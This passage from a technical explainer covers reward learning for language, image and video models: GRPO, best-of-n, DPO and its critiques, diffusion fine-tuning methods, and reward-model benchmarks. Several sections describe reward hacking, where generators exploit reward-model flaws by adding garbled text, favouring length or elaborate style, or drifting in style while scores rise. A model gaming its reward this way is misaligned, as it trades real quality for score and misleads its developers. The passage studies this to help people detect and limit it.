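| First | 1 | −2 | −1.07 |
| Second | 2 | −1 | −0.53 |
| Third | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 6 | 3 | 1.60 |

Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so the update makes the whole fourth answer more probable, even if one of its sentences is poor. GRPO adds the KL penalty to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

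Adding 10 to all four rewards would not change the advantages. This suits a reward model fitted to comparisons, because comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation is more questionable. Rewards of 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 and 3.06 give the same advantages as 1, 2, 3 and 6, so differences that may only be noise in the reward model change the language model as much as real ones.

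GRPO saves the memory a value model would use, but it usually needs many more answers per prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group. The original loss also divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a token in a 100-token answer counts ten times as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. *GRPO-λ* (2025) describes this as a bias toward short answers, which is true of answers with above-average rewards. Among below-average answers, the division favors long ones, because each of their tokens is penalized less. A later variant averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch instead.

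### Choosing among finished answers

In best-of-n sampling, the reference model generates n answers, the reward model scores them, and the program returns the one with the highest score. The language model itself is unchanged. The choice depends only on how the answers rank, so the reward's scale and its unknown constant have no effect.

Selection also moves the output away from the reference model, and a short calculation shows how far. Suppose no two answers tie and no single answer is very probable. Rank all possible answers by reward and let u be the share of the reference model's output that scores lower than a given answer. For that answer to win, the other n − 1 draws must all score lower, which happens with probability uⁿ⁻¹, and any of the n draws could be the winner. Selection therefore multiplies the answer's probability by n uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this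 factor over the winners. The average of log u over the winners is −1/n, so the divergence is

log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives a divergence of 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.86 for n = 128. The divergence grows more slowly than the compute required, which is proportional to n.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula, which many researchers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Suppose a prompt has two equally likely answers, so that best-of-n returns the worse one only when all n draws produce it. In that case the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives similar bounds for other measures. For the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over the reference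 model's answers, the bound is n − 1 − log n. This bound is large (12.2 nats at n = 16) because selection makes the reference model's worst answers extremely rare.

Best-of-n can come close to the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence. In the earlier example, answers A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The best of four draws is A 6% of the time, B 35% and C 59%. The average reward is 1.53 at a divergence of 0.56 nats, while a tilted distribution with the same divergence averages 1.55. However, the model has to write n answers every time someone uses it, whereas reinforcement learning does most of its extra computation once, during training.

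### Steering token by token

Guided decoding applies the reward while the model is still writing. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, write the tilted distribution one token at a time. The reference probability of each possible next token is multiplied by exp(q/β), where q is a forecast of the final reward if the model chooses that token:

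q = β log (average of exp(final reward / β) over the reference model's continuations).

Suppose that answer A in the example begins with "Yes" and that B and C begin with "No". The reference model gives each first word a probability of 0.5. After "Yes", the reward is certain to be 0, so q is 0. After "No", the reference model continues with B 60% of the time and C 40% of the time. At β = 1, q is log(0.6e + 0.4e²), or 1.52. This is more than the average reward of 1.4 because the exponential gives extra weight to the better continuation. Reweighting the first word gives "No" a probability of 0.82. Reweighting the continuations after "No" in the same way gives B an overall probability of 0.29 and C 0.53, the same as in the tilted distribution.

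For real text, q is unknown. A program can estimate it by sampling many continuations of every candidate token, which is slow, or developers can train a value model to predict it. Scoring the unfinished answer with the ordinary reward model is simpler, but those scores may mean little because the model was trained only on complete answers. Guided decoding also needs many more scores than best-of-n sampling. With ten candidates for each token of a 500-token answer, it needs 5,000, whereas best-of-16 needs 16. Its advantage is that it can avoid a bad opening before the rest of the answer is generated.

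### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids both the separate reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues take the formula that recovers a reward from the tilted distribution and substitute it into the Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). The difference between the rewards of the chosen answer y_w and the rejected answer y_l becomes

β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] + β log Z(x) − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] − β log Z(x).

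Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the two Z terms are equal and cancel. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can compute:

loss = −log σ(β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]).

Training adjusts π, the language model itself, to lower this loss. The quantity β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], called the implicit reward, replaces the reward model's output.

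Training starts with π equal to π_ref, so both implicit rewards are zero, the predicted chance of the rater's choice is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the chosen answer 20 times as probable and the rejected one one-twentieth as probable. The gap between the implicit rewards is then 0.6, the predicted chance rises to 65%, and the loss falls to 0.44. Each step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by the current predicted chance that the rater would prefer the rejected answer. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weight.

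However, the loss depends only on the gap. If the chosen answer becomes 20 times less probable and the rejected one 8,000 times less probable, the loss is also 0.44. The probability that both lose must go to other answers, possibly ones no rater has seen. Several research groups have observed the chosen answer losing probability during DPO. A reward model can also misjudge new answers, but in reinforcement learning it at least scores them as the language model starts to produce them.

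### When DPO and reinforcement learning agree

Rafailov and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can represent any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO therefore has the same optimum as fitting a reward model and then maximising its reward, provided that the comparisons are unlimited and cover all answers, and that the language model can represent any distribution. Shi and colleagues work out what happens when the networks are more limited but the data is still unlimited and the optimisation perfect.

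| | Language model can represent the optimum | Language model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model can represent the true reward | Equal | Reinforcement learning is at least as good |
| Reward model cannot | DPO is at least as good | Either can win |

They tested these cases with GPT-2-large, treating an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They limited the language model by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. The results matched the table. Reinforcement learning did better when only the language model was limited, and DPO did better when only the reward model was. DPO did worse in the first case even though these runs used online DPO, which draws fresh pairs of answers from the current model during training.

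The upper right case matters in practice because a language model has far fewer weights than there are possible answers, so raising the probability of one answer shifts others too. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an extreme example, a toy model with three answers and a single adjustable number. Increasing the number makes the second-best answer more probable and the best one less probable. If nearly all the comparisons are between the second-best answer and the worst, DPO moves the number in the wrong direction. At β = 1, the probabilities are as follows.

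| Answer | True reward | Before training | After DPO | After reinforcement learning with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 2 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Second-best | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Worst | 0 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Average reward | | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.42 |

The labels in this example are plentiful and follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so more data of the same kind would not help, but comparing the best answer with the second-best more often would help. The example proves that DPO can make a model worse, but not that it often does, because a model with billions of weights is much less constrained than one with a single adjustable number.

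Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number for each answer in the training data. These numbers account for the part of the reward that the language model can't represent, and a penalty keeps them from changing the solution that reinforcement learning would reach. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and tested it on the exam questions in MMLU-Pro. The original model answered 25.4% correctly. DPO raised this to 27.1%, and AuxDPO raised it to 39.3%. The main results compare AuxDPO only with other direct methods, so they don't show whether it matches reinforcement learning.

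DPO can also need more data than a reward model. Shi and colleagues analyse a two-token task in which only k out of d features affect the reward. After n comparisons, a reward model fitted to find such a simple rule can have an error of about k log d / n, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, this is 69/n against 1,000/n, ignoring constant factors. A reward model only has to score finished answers, but DPO's language model has to get the probability of every token right. That probability depends on the forecast q from guided decoding, and so on everything the reference model might write next. Ordinary reward models aren't explicitly fitted to find simple rules, so the difference may be smaller in practice. But when the researchers trained both on 1,000 to 9,000 real comparisons, the reward model did better than DPO as data became scarce.

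*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) adds another criticism by proving that DPO and many of its variants can't improve a model on prompts it handles poorly without making it worse on prompts where it was already ideal. The paper defines the ideal as a distribution that reflects how often people prefer each answer. If the reference model already matches this distribution, the implicit rewards are all zero, but the comparisons still favour some answers, so training moves the model away. The paper's alternative, EXPO, uses losses without an implicit reward and is reported to have higher win rates than DPO. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same problem as DPO, because the tilted distribution also differs from the reference model whenever two possible answers have different rewards.

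*On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) shows that fitting a reward model is approximately the same as imitating the chosen answers. The approximation replaces the reference model with an even mixture of the two answers in each pair. The paper's method, DIL, drops the Bradley–Terry assumption and trains the language model to match the distribution of chosen answers. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, DIL minimises the KL divergence from the model to the data, so the model tends to concentrate on a few good answers rather than cover all of them.

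### Comparisons between the methods

Early results favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with human-written ones. DPO's summaries won 61% of these comparisons and PPO's won 57%. DPO's best result also beat best-of-n's. People who compared DPO's and PPO's summaries directly chose DPO's 58% of the time. In a dialogue task, DPO did about as well as choosing the best of 128 answers. But Shi and colleagues describe the reward model in these experiments as relatively weak, which may have put PPO at a disadvantage. They also cite two comparisons from 2024, on Tülu 2 and Llama models, in which reinforcement learning did better when the reward was good.

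*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) compares 7- and 8-billion-parameter models trained with DPO, PPO and GRPO, using the same reward model and about 7,500 real user prompts. For DPO, the reward model labelled pairs of answers that the language model had written before training. Across seven benchmarks, GRPO usually scored one to three points above PPO and about five above DPO. The table gives the results for models that answer without reasoning first. The chat column averages three benchmarks with language models as judges, and IFEval tests simple instructions such as "do not use commas".

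| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, chat | Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | Qwen2.5-7B, chat | Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 7.1 | 50.5 | 12.0 | 46.6 |
| Then DPO | 19.3 | 51.4 | 19.0 | 44.7 |
| Then PPO | 25.2 | 42.0 | 26.5 | 46.0 |
| Then GRPO | 32.1 | 36.8 | 31.0 | 38.4 |

GRPO gained the most in chat but lost the most on IFEval. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the loss to the reward model, which is poor at judging whether an answer follows a precise instruction. A method that raises the reward more effectively can do more damage to whatever the reward leaves out. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function, because PPO and GRPO drew new answers during training while DPO learned from answers written beforehand.

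### What open models use

Published recipes for open models include all three approaches. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training with GRPO and reports that it improved benchmark results and agreement with human preferences, especially where data for supervised fine-tuning was scarce. According to Bhaskar and colleagues, Meta trained its Llama 3.1 Instruct models (2024) with rejection sampling and repeated rounds of preference optimization. Rejection sampling applies best-of-n during training. The language model learns to imitate whichever of several answers the reward model scores highest. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* reports that practitioners use DPO mostly for models that are already well aligned and for clean data, because it can exploit answer length and overfit to wrong labels.

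For mathematics and programming, developers now commonly replace the learned reward with a program that checks the answer, and they can train with the same algorithms, including GRPO. Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether such programs make a learned reward unnecessary, again starting from the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B.

| GRPO training | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | MATH-500 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
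| None | 26.8 | 13.0 |
| Mathematics only, with an answer checker | 25.3 | 21.5 |
| Chat only, with the learned reward | 46.7 | 18.8 |
| Both in equal parts | 36.6 | 21.4 |

Training with the learned reward improved both mathematics and chat, while training on mathematics alone did not improve chat. The mixture kept nearly all of the gain in mathematics and about half of the gain in chat.

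## Reward functions for image and video models

Developers of image and video models still rely heavily on learned rewards because a program can't check whether a picture looks good as reliably as it can check a mathematical answer. They train the reward model on comparisons, using the same Bradley–Terry loss as for text, but its input is a prompt and an image or video. Steering the generator toward higher reward requires different methods than for text, because a diffusion model doesn't provide the exact probability of its output, as a language model does.

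### Reward models for images

Researchers built the first widely used image reward models from CLIP and BLIP, networks trained to match pictures with captions. ImageReward (2023) uses BLIP. PickScore (2023) uses CLIP and was trained on users' choices between images in a web application. The first Human Preference Score (HPS) was trained only on Stable Diffusion images, so *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) collected comparisons of images drawn from both nine generators and a set of captioned photographs. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) introduced MPS, which scores several aspects of an image separately.

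This data soon became outdated as generators improved. For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) gathered 1.17 million comparisons covering images from 16 generators and high-quality photographs. Except for pairs taken from Midjourney users' own choices, 9 to 19 people judged each pair, and the researchers kept pairs with a clear consensus. They also replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model (a language model that accepts images as well as text). *HPSv3++* (2026) extends this reward model with 212,000 comparisons of images from Qwen-Image, a newer generator.

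The last three columns give the percentage of held-out human choices that each model predicts correctly. Pick-a-Pic is PickScore's dataset and HPDv3 is HPSv3's.

| Reward model | Comparisons in its dataset | Underlying network | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPDv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 137,000 | BLIP | 65.1 | 61.1 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 584,000 | CLIP | 61.6 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
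| HPS | 25,000 (best of several) | CLIP | 61.2 | 66.7 | 63.8 |
| HPSv2 | 798,000 | CLIP | 65.7 | 63.8 | 65.3 |
| MPS | 918,000 | CLIP | 67.5 | 63.1 | 64.3 |
| HPSv3 | 1.17 million | Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.8 | 72.8 | 76.9 |
| HPSv3++ | 212,000 more | Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.0 | 70.5 | 86.7 |

Accuracy on ImageReward's test set has barely improved in three years. Disagreement between raters may limit accuracy there, whereas HPDv3 consists mostly of pairs on which people agreed. Most of HPSv3's gain on HPDv3 comes from its larger network. When Ma and colleagues trained CLIP on the same comparisons, it reached only 63.5%, and a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL reached 66.3%. HPSv3 also predicts a mean and a spread for each reward, but this added only 0.6 points.

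The HPSv3++ results need more caution. Annotators judged beauty and faithfulness to the prompt separately, and the researchers then discarded the roughly one third of labels that both HPSv3 and a vision-language model disagreed with. The model's accuracy on its own test pairs (79.1% for beauty and 88.1% for faithfulness) therefore leaves out many choices that automated judges fail to predict. The jump on HPDv3 is surprising because ten points of it came from a second training stage that used unlabelled images but no new human labels. Before that stage, the model had trained on the new comparisons and scored 76.5%.

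Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, tested a more basic ability by giving reward models one image with two captions and checking which caption scored higher. On Winoground, where the two captions describe the same things in different arrangements, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 scored between 54% and 57%, close to guessing. HPSv3 scored 66.9%, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 83.4% without any preference training. Su and colleagues take Qwen2.5-VL-7B to be the network underlying HPSv3 and conclude that preference training damaged it. Ma and colleagues name the older Qwen2-VL as the underlying network, so the version difference may explain part of the gap. But Su and colleagues saw the same kind of damage when they trained a smaller network themselves.

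They attribute the problem to the data. Two images for the same prompt usually differ in style as well as correctness, so a network can predict many choices from style alone. CrossPairs adds comparisons between two captions for the same image. Because the image doesn't change, only how well it matches each caption can explain the choice. These pairs also connect the rewards for different prompts, whereas ordinary comparisons leave an unknown constant in each prompt's rewards.

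In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model based on Qwen3.6-27B with far more data, about 5 million votes from the voting website Arena. They randomly altered brightness, contrast and saturation during training to make the reward less sensitive to them, since *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) lists these among the features that generators exploit. Another approach is to have the reward model reason in words before it judges. *RationalRewards* (2026) reports that such a model with 8 billion parameters predicts human choices better than open reward models that output only a number.

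### Reward models for video

People find videos hard to compare. In *SoliReward* (2025), annotators agreed only 54.7% of the time when they judged pairs of videos, but more often when they judged one video at a time as good or bad. Pairs may be harder to judge because two videos usually differ in many ways at once. *IsoVRBench* (2026) changed one property at a time, for example by shuffling the frames, and people gave the intended answer 96.4% of the time on average.

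Reward models for video are weak predictors of human judgments. In *SoliReward*'s tests, VideoScore predicted 62.3% of human labels in the paper's own data and 67.1% in an outside dataset. VideoAlign's reward model, also called VideoReward, predicted 54.4% and 71.6%. An image reward model can judge a video by averaging its scores for individual frames, but *VideoScore2* (2025) reports that ImageReward predicted only 58.6% of overall preferences this way.

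Motion is particularly hard to reward correctly. *DenseDPO* (2025) found that annotators tend to prefer clean slow-motion clips to lively ones with visual faults, and that reward models trained on such choices inherit the bias. But in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026), 25 raters compared edited videos with versions in which the researchers had suppressed the movement, and they rejected the suppressed versions. VideoReward's motion score favored the suppressed versions, averaging −0.13 for them and −0.65 for genuine motion. A reward designed to measure motion agreed with the raters' majority in 87% of trials. *GenRM-Flow* (2026) instead had 40 trained annotators compare videos from ten generators on motion quality alone, which yielded 84,597 pairs after filtering.

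### Why diffusion models need other methods

A diffusion model usually takes tens of denoising steps to make an image, but the reward model scores only the finished image, so the score doesn't show which steps were good. The probability of the finished image is also impractical to compute, because it requires adding up every path from noise to that image. Reinforcement learning and DPO for language models need such probabilities. Methods for diffusion models either use a substitute for them or avoid them.

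| Method | What it needs | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising as a series of decisions | Rewards for new images and a record of their denoising steps | The model's weights |
| Reward gradients | A reward model that gives gradients | The model's weights |
| Diffusion-DPO | Existing comparisons | The model's weights |
| Regression | Rewards for new images | The model's weights |
| Guidance | A reward and its gradient for noisy images | Only the sampling of each image |

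### Denoising as a series of decisions

DDPO and DPOK, both from 2023, treat each denoising step as a decision. The network takes a noisy image, its noise level and the prompt, and predicts the average of the slightly cleaner image that comes next. The sampler adds a little random noise to this average, and the resulting image is the decision. The probability density of each step is therefore easy to compute, although that of the finished image is not.

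Suppose the network predicts an average of 0.40 for one pixel, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, and the sampler draws 0.50. Apart from a constant, the log-probability of that step is −0.10² / (2 × 0.10²), or −0.5. If training moves the predicted average to 0.45, the log-probability rises to −0.125, making the same step 1.45 times as probable. Training raises the probability of steps that produced high-reward images and lowers the probability of those that produced low-reward images. The reward can be any program that outputs a number, including one that reads the text in an image.

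DDPO maximises the reward alone, while DPOK adds a KL penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. *Reward-Directed Score-Based Diffusion Models via q-Learning* (Gao, Zha and Zhou, 2025) compared the two methods on a simple dataset of points arranged in a spiral. DDPO's outputs drifted too far from the original points. DPOK did about as well as the paper's own method as long as the pretrained model was good, since a penalty for moving away from a poor model can't help much.

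Flow models raise another difficulty, because their usual sampler adds no noise after the start. Each step has only one possible outcome, so there is no probability to raise or lower. Flow-GRPO (2025) adds noise at each step and adjusts the velocity to compensate, which in theory leaves the distribution of images unchanged. It then applies GRPO to groups of images for the same prompt.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey its successors in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*. BranchGRPO and TreeGRPO split the denoising path into branches, so that images share their early steps and then diverge. DenseGRPO assigns rewards to intermediate steps. Others reduce the computation needed for sampling or make it more accurate. Most still have to store the whole denoising path, which takes a lot of memory, and they learn from noisy estimates.

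Flow-GRPO gives every step the same credit for the final reward. This is a crude approximation, because early steps settle the layout and late ones the fine detail. Chen, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAST*, give each reward its own weight at each step. Suppose a developer wants layout and detail to count equally over two steps. Instead of four weights of 0.25, their method might use these:

| | First step | Second step | Total |
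|---|---|---|---|
| Layout reward | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Detail reward | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Chen and colleagues choose the weights by adding noise to images from a stronger generator, having the current model denoise them several times, and averaging each reward. If a reward's average rises sharply between two noise levels, they give that reward more weight at the corresponding step. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with two sets of four rewards. The method improved the training rewards for one set and matched the ordinary approach for the other. For both sets, it improved the scores from every reward model held back for testing.

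### Sending the reward's gradient through the sampler

A score measures only how good an image is. If the reward model is a neural network, its gradient also gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the score, which is about three million numbers for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. ReFL and DRaFT backpropagate this gradient through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. Both methods take a set of prompts and a reward model as input, and neither needs to compute probabilities.

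This method can't use rewards that have no gradient, such as the output of a program that detects objects or reads text. A large vision-language model has gradients, but calculating them may take too much memory and computation, and a long denoising path adds to both. In *FewStepRL*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) shortened this path by training models that need only one to four network evaluations per image instead of tens. They compared seven training methods on a few-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Reward gradients worked best whenever they were available and practical to compute, and even plain ReFL was a strong baseline. However, reward gradients direct training toward exploiting flaws in the reward model as precisely as toward making better images.

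### Diffusion-DPO and ranked lists

Diffusion-DPO trains a generator on existing comparisons and needs no reward model. It replaces the log-ratio of probabilities in DPO's loss with a difference in denoising error. As Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, write it, the substitute for a finished image is the average over noise levels and random noise of

s = ω × (reference model's squared error − trained model's squared error),

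where each error measures how badly a model predicts the noise added to the image, and ω is a weight for the noise level. A positive s means that the trained model denoises the image better than the reference does. The substitution works because the usual diffusion loss comes from a bound on the log-likelihood. However, the difference between two such bounds is only an approximation to the log-ratio and may be too high or too low.

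The loss is then the familiar

−log σ(β(s_w − s_l)),

where s_w belongs to the preferred image and s_l to the rejected one. In training, the program draws a noise level and some noise for each pair and computes the loss from those. The average of these sampled losses is an upper bound on the loss that the averages of s would give. Suppose ω is 1 and the reference model's error is 0.200 on both images. If the trained model's errors are 0.198 on the preferred image and 0.203 on the rejected one, then s_w is 0.002 and s_l is −0.003. At β = 200, the predicted chance of the rater's choice is σ(1), or 73%. As with text, only the gap matters, so the loss can fall even while the model gets worse at both images.

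Datasets such as Pick-a-Pic often contain several images per prompt. Diffusion LPO learns from their full ranking. Diffusion LAIR, the method in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, scores them with a reward model and also uses the sizes of the gaps. For N images it gives image i the weight

w_i = exp(r_i/τ) / (sum of exp(r_j/τ) over the group) − 1/N,

where τ is a temperature that controls how strongly the best image dominates. Four images with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 at τ = 1 get weights of −0.22, −0.16, −0.01 and 0.39, so training raises s for the best image and lowers it for the others. A penalty of strength λ on the square of s makes the ideal value N × w_i / (2λ), which is finite. DPO's loss, by contrast, keeps falling as the gap widens. Wang and colleagues report that their method beats earlier preference methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, but both generators are several years old.

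### Regression on finished images

Several recent methods return to the ordinary training loss of flow models. The generator makes a batch of images and the reward model scores them. These methods then add fresh noise to the finished images and train the network to predict a velocity, as in pre-training, except that the reward shifts the target. The loss doesn't depend on the sampling path that produced an image, so these methods don't have to store that path.

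DiffusionNFT is the best-known example. Li, Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Regression-Based Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, show that its loss amounts to a regression toward

v_old + A × (u − v_old).

Here v_old is the velocity predicted by the model that made the image, u is the usual training target for that image, and A is its advantage. If v_old is 1.0 and u is 1.6, an advantage of 0.5 gives a target of 1.3, which moves the model toward the image, while an advantage of −0.5 gives a target of 0.7, which moves it away.

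Li and colleagues also explain why this can fail. The tilted distribution weights images by the exponential of the reward, as does FlowAWR. DiffusionNFT's weights are linear in the reward, which corresponds to multiplying an image's probability by 1 + A, where A is the image's advantage. An advantage below −1 would make the probability negative, which is impossible. In the run they examined, at least one image had an advantage below −1 in 86.8% of training steps, and training later collapsed. Their method, DiffusionRFT, subtracts a threshold from the rewards and sets negative weights to zero, which prevented the collapse and reached higher rewards.

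Zhu and colleagues train the generator so that its implicit reward matches the reward model's scores. Like Diffusion-DPO, they use denoising errors in place of probabilities. An unknown constant for each prompt would normally prevent a direct match, so they cancel it by subtracting the group average from both the implicit rewards and the scores, a method they call centered reward distillation. Regression methods usually update the reference model during training, which lets small departures from the pretrained model accumulate. To limit this, Zhu and colleagues add a KL penalty toward the pretrained model.

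In Lin and colleagues' experiments, DiffusionNFT-style methods generally reached high rewards in relatively few training rounds, although a single round could require a lot of computation. Lin and colleagues recommend these group-based methods when the reward's gradient is unavailable or takes too much computation to obtain.

### Guiding an unchanged model

Reward guidance changes how the sampler makes each image and leaves the weights alone. The goal is again the tilted distribution. Let x_t be the noisy image at noise level t, x_0 the finished image and c the prompt. The exact guided update replaces the denoising gradient with

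reference denoising gradient + ∇ log E[exp(r(x_0, c)/β) | x_t].

The average E runs over images from the reference model that could have become x_t after the addition of noise. The symbol ∇ means the gradient with respect to x_t. The new term is the gradient of q/β, where q is the same kind of forecast that guided decoding uses for text. For a flow model in which t runs from 0 for data to 1 for pure noise, Li and colleagues' equations give the equivalent velocity

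v_guided = v_ref − [t/(1 − t)] × ∇ log E[exp(r(x_0, c)/β) | x_t].

For example, suppose an image is one pixel whose brightness has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the reward equals the brightness, and β is 1. The tilted distribution has mean 1 and the same variance. At t = 0.5, the gradient of the new term is 1, so guidance lowers the velocity by 1. The sampler follows the velocity backwards, so a step of length 0.1 leaves the pixel 0.1 brighter than it would be without guidance.

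Classifier guidance is the special case in which exp(r/β) is the probability that an image belongs to a given class. The average is then the probability that a classifier would assign to that class given the noisy image, so developers can train a classifier on noisy images and use its gradient. For a general reward, programs often estimate the finished image from the noisy one, score the estimate and take the gradient of that score. This approximation is poor at high noise, where the estimate is blurry, unlike the images the reward model was trained on. Guidance also makes every image slower to generate.

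A simpler option is to select images between rounds of denoising. Ma and colleagues generate a batch of images, keep the one with the highest HPSv3 reward, add noise to it and let the model continue denoising. Four rounds raised the average reward from 11.59 to 12.84. In a small study, people preferred images selected with HPSv3 to those selected with ImageReward in 87% of comparisons.

### Gains for people and losses in variety

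The clearest evidence that people prefer the trained models comes from blind votes on Arena. Ban and colleagues trained two strong generators with DiffusionNFT and submitted them to the site's leaderboard. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 to 1,202 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, this 69-point gain means that people would choose the trained model over the original about 60% of the time. Ideogram-4 rose from 1,204 to 1,224, which implies a preference of about 53%, but the margins of error (4 and 13 points) make this gain less certain. The researchers work for the company that runs Arena, and they trained the reward model on votes from the same site, so the gain may be smaller among other users.

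These results required more than the learned reward. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on their Arena reward or on PickScore alone, the reward kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell. The generator added unrequested, garbled text, or drifted toward photographs even when the prompt specified a cartoon. The final recipe added written checks that the image contained what the prompt specified. It also cancelled any positive preference reward when a vision-language model detected a known fault.

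Better reward models can improve prompt-following too. Su and colleagues used CrossPairs to raise scores on GenEval, which tests whether an image shows the requested objects, attributes and arrangement. Scores rose by an average of 4.0% when they selected the best of several images and 5.5% when they used reinforcement learning. In the *HPSv3++* study, 12 people compared images for 100 prompts from two versions of Qwen-Image, one trained with HPSv3 and the other with HPSv3++. They preferred the HPSv3++ version 77.5% of the time.

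Raising an image's score on one reward doesn't always raise it on another. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) chose SDXL's random starting noise to raise the HPSv2 score. On more than half of 100 prompts, the image from ordinary noise scored higher on ImageReward than the image from the chosen noise.

Training also makes a generator's images more alike. *HPSv3++* reports that as images lost variety during reinforcement learning, the spread of HPSv3's scores within a group of images shrank from 1.07 to 0.82. The spread of scores from the paper's own reward model grew from 1.23 to 2.67, which the paper presents as a better ability to tell images apart. But the researchers had trained that model to spread its scores more widely late in training, so the larger spread doesn't show that the images stayed varied or that the model ranked them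 correctly.

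## How learned rewards are tested and how they fail when optimised

Developers can test a reward model before training with it. They have it score answers whose quality they know, then count how often the better answer gets the higher reward. A high count is a good sign, but training pushes the generative model toward high-reward outputs, including kinds that the test didn't cover. Past a certain point, the learned reward can keep rising while real quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

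### Benchmarks for text

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used test with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model scores four answers, only one of which is acceptable, and it passes if that answer gets the highest reward. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time on these prompts. Five of the test's six parts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u.

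The sixth part, Ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5, "violet" 4 and "brown" 2. Both right answers beat the wrong one, and the gap between the lower right answer and the wrong one (2) is larger than the gap between the two right answers (1), so the model does well. If "violet" got 2.5, the order would still be correct, but the gap between "red" and "violet" (2.5) would be much larger than the gap between "violet" and "brown" (0.5), so training on these rewards would mostly teach a language model to answer "red".

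Leading reward models score 20 or more points lower here than on the original RewardBench. Some of that drop may come from the format. A reward model that ranks 90% of individual pairs correctly can pick the right answer out of four between 70% and 90% of the time, depending on how often its mistakes fall on the same prompts.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models detect small errors and ignore style. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a copy that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". A longer version of the wrong answer got 4.66. The benchmark has 1,327 prompts, each with a right and a wrong answer, and most of the answers come from GPT-4o. Each answer appears in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. The benchmark compares every right version with every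 wrong one, which gives nine comparisons per prompt, and groups them by whether style helps or misleads.

The table compares the scores of two reward models from the developer Skywork with those of a hypothetical reward that responds only to elaborate style. The 2024 model led the benchmark when it came out. The later model's figures come from *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

| Comparisons | Style alone | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B |
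|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: the right answer is more elaborate | 100% | 89.0% | 91.9% |
| Normal: both have the same style | 50% | 74.7% | 85.7% |
| Hard: the wrong answer is more elaborate | 0% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Average | 50% | 70.1% | 82.6% |

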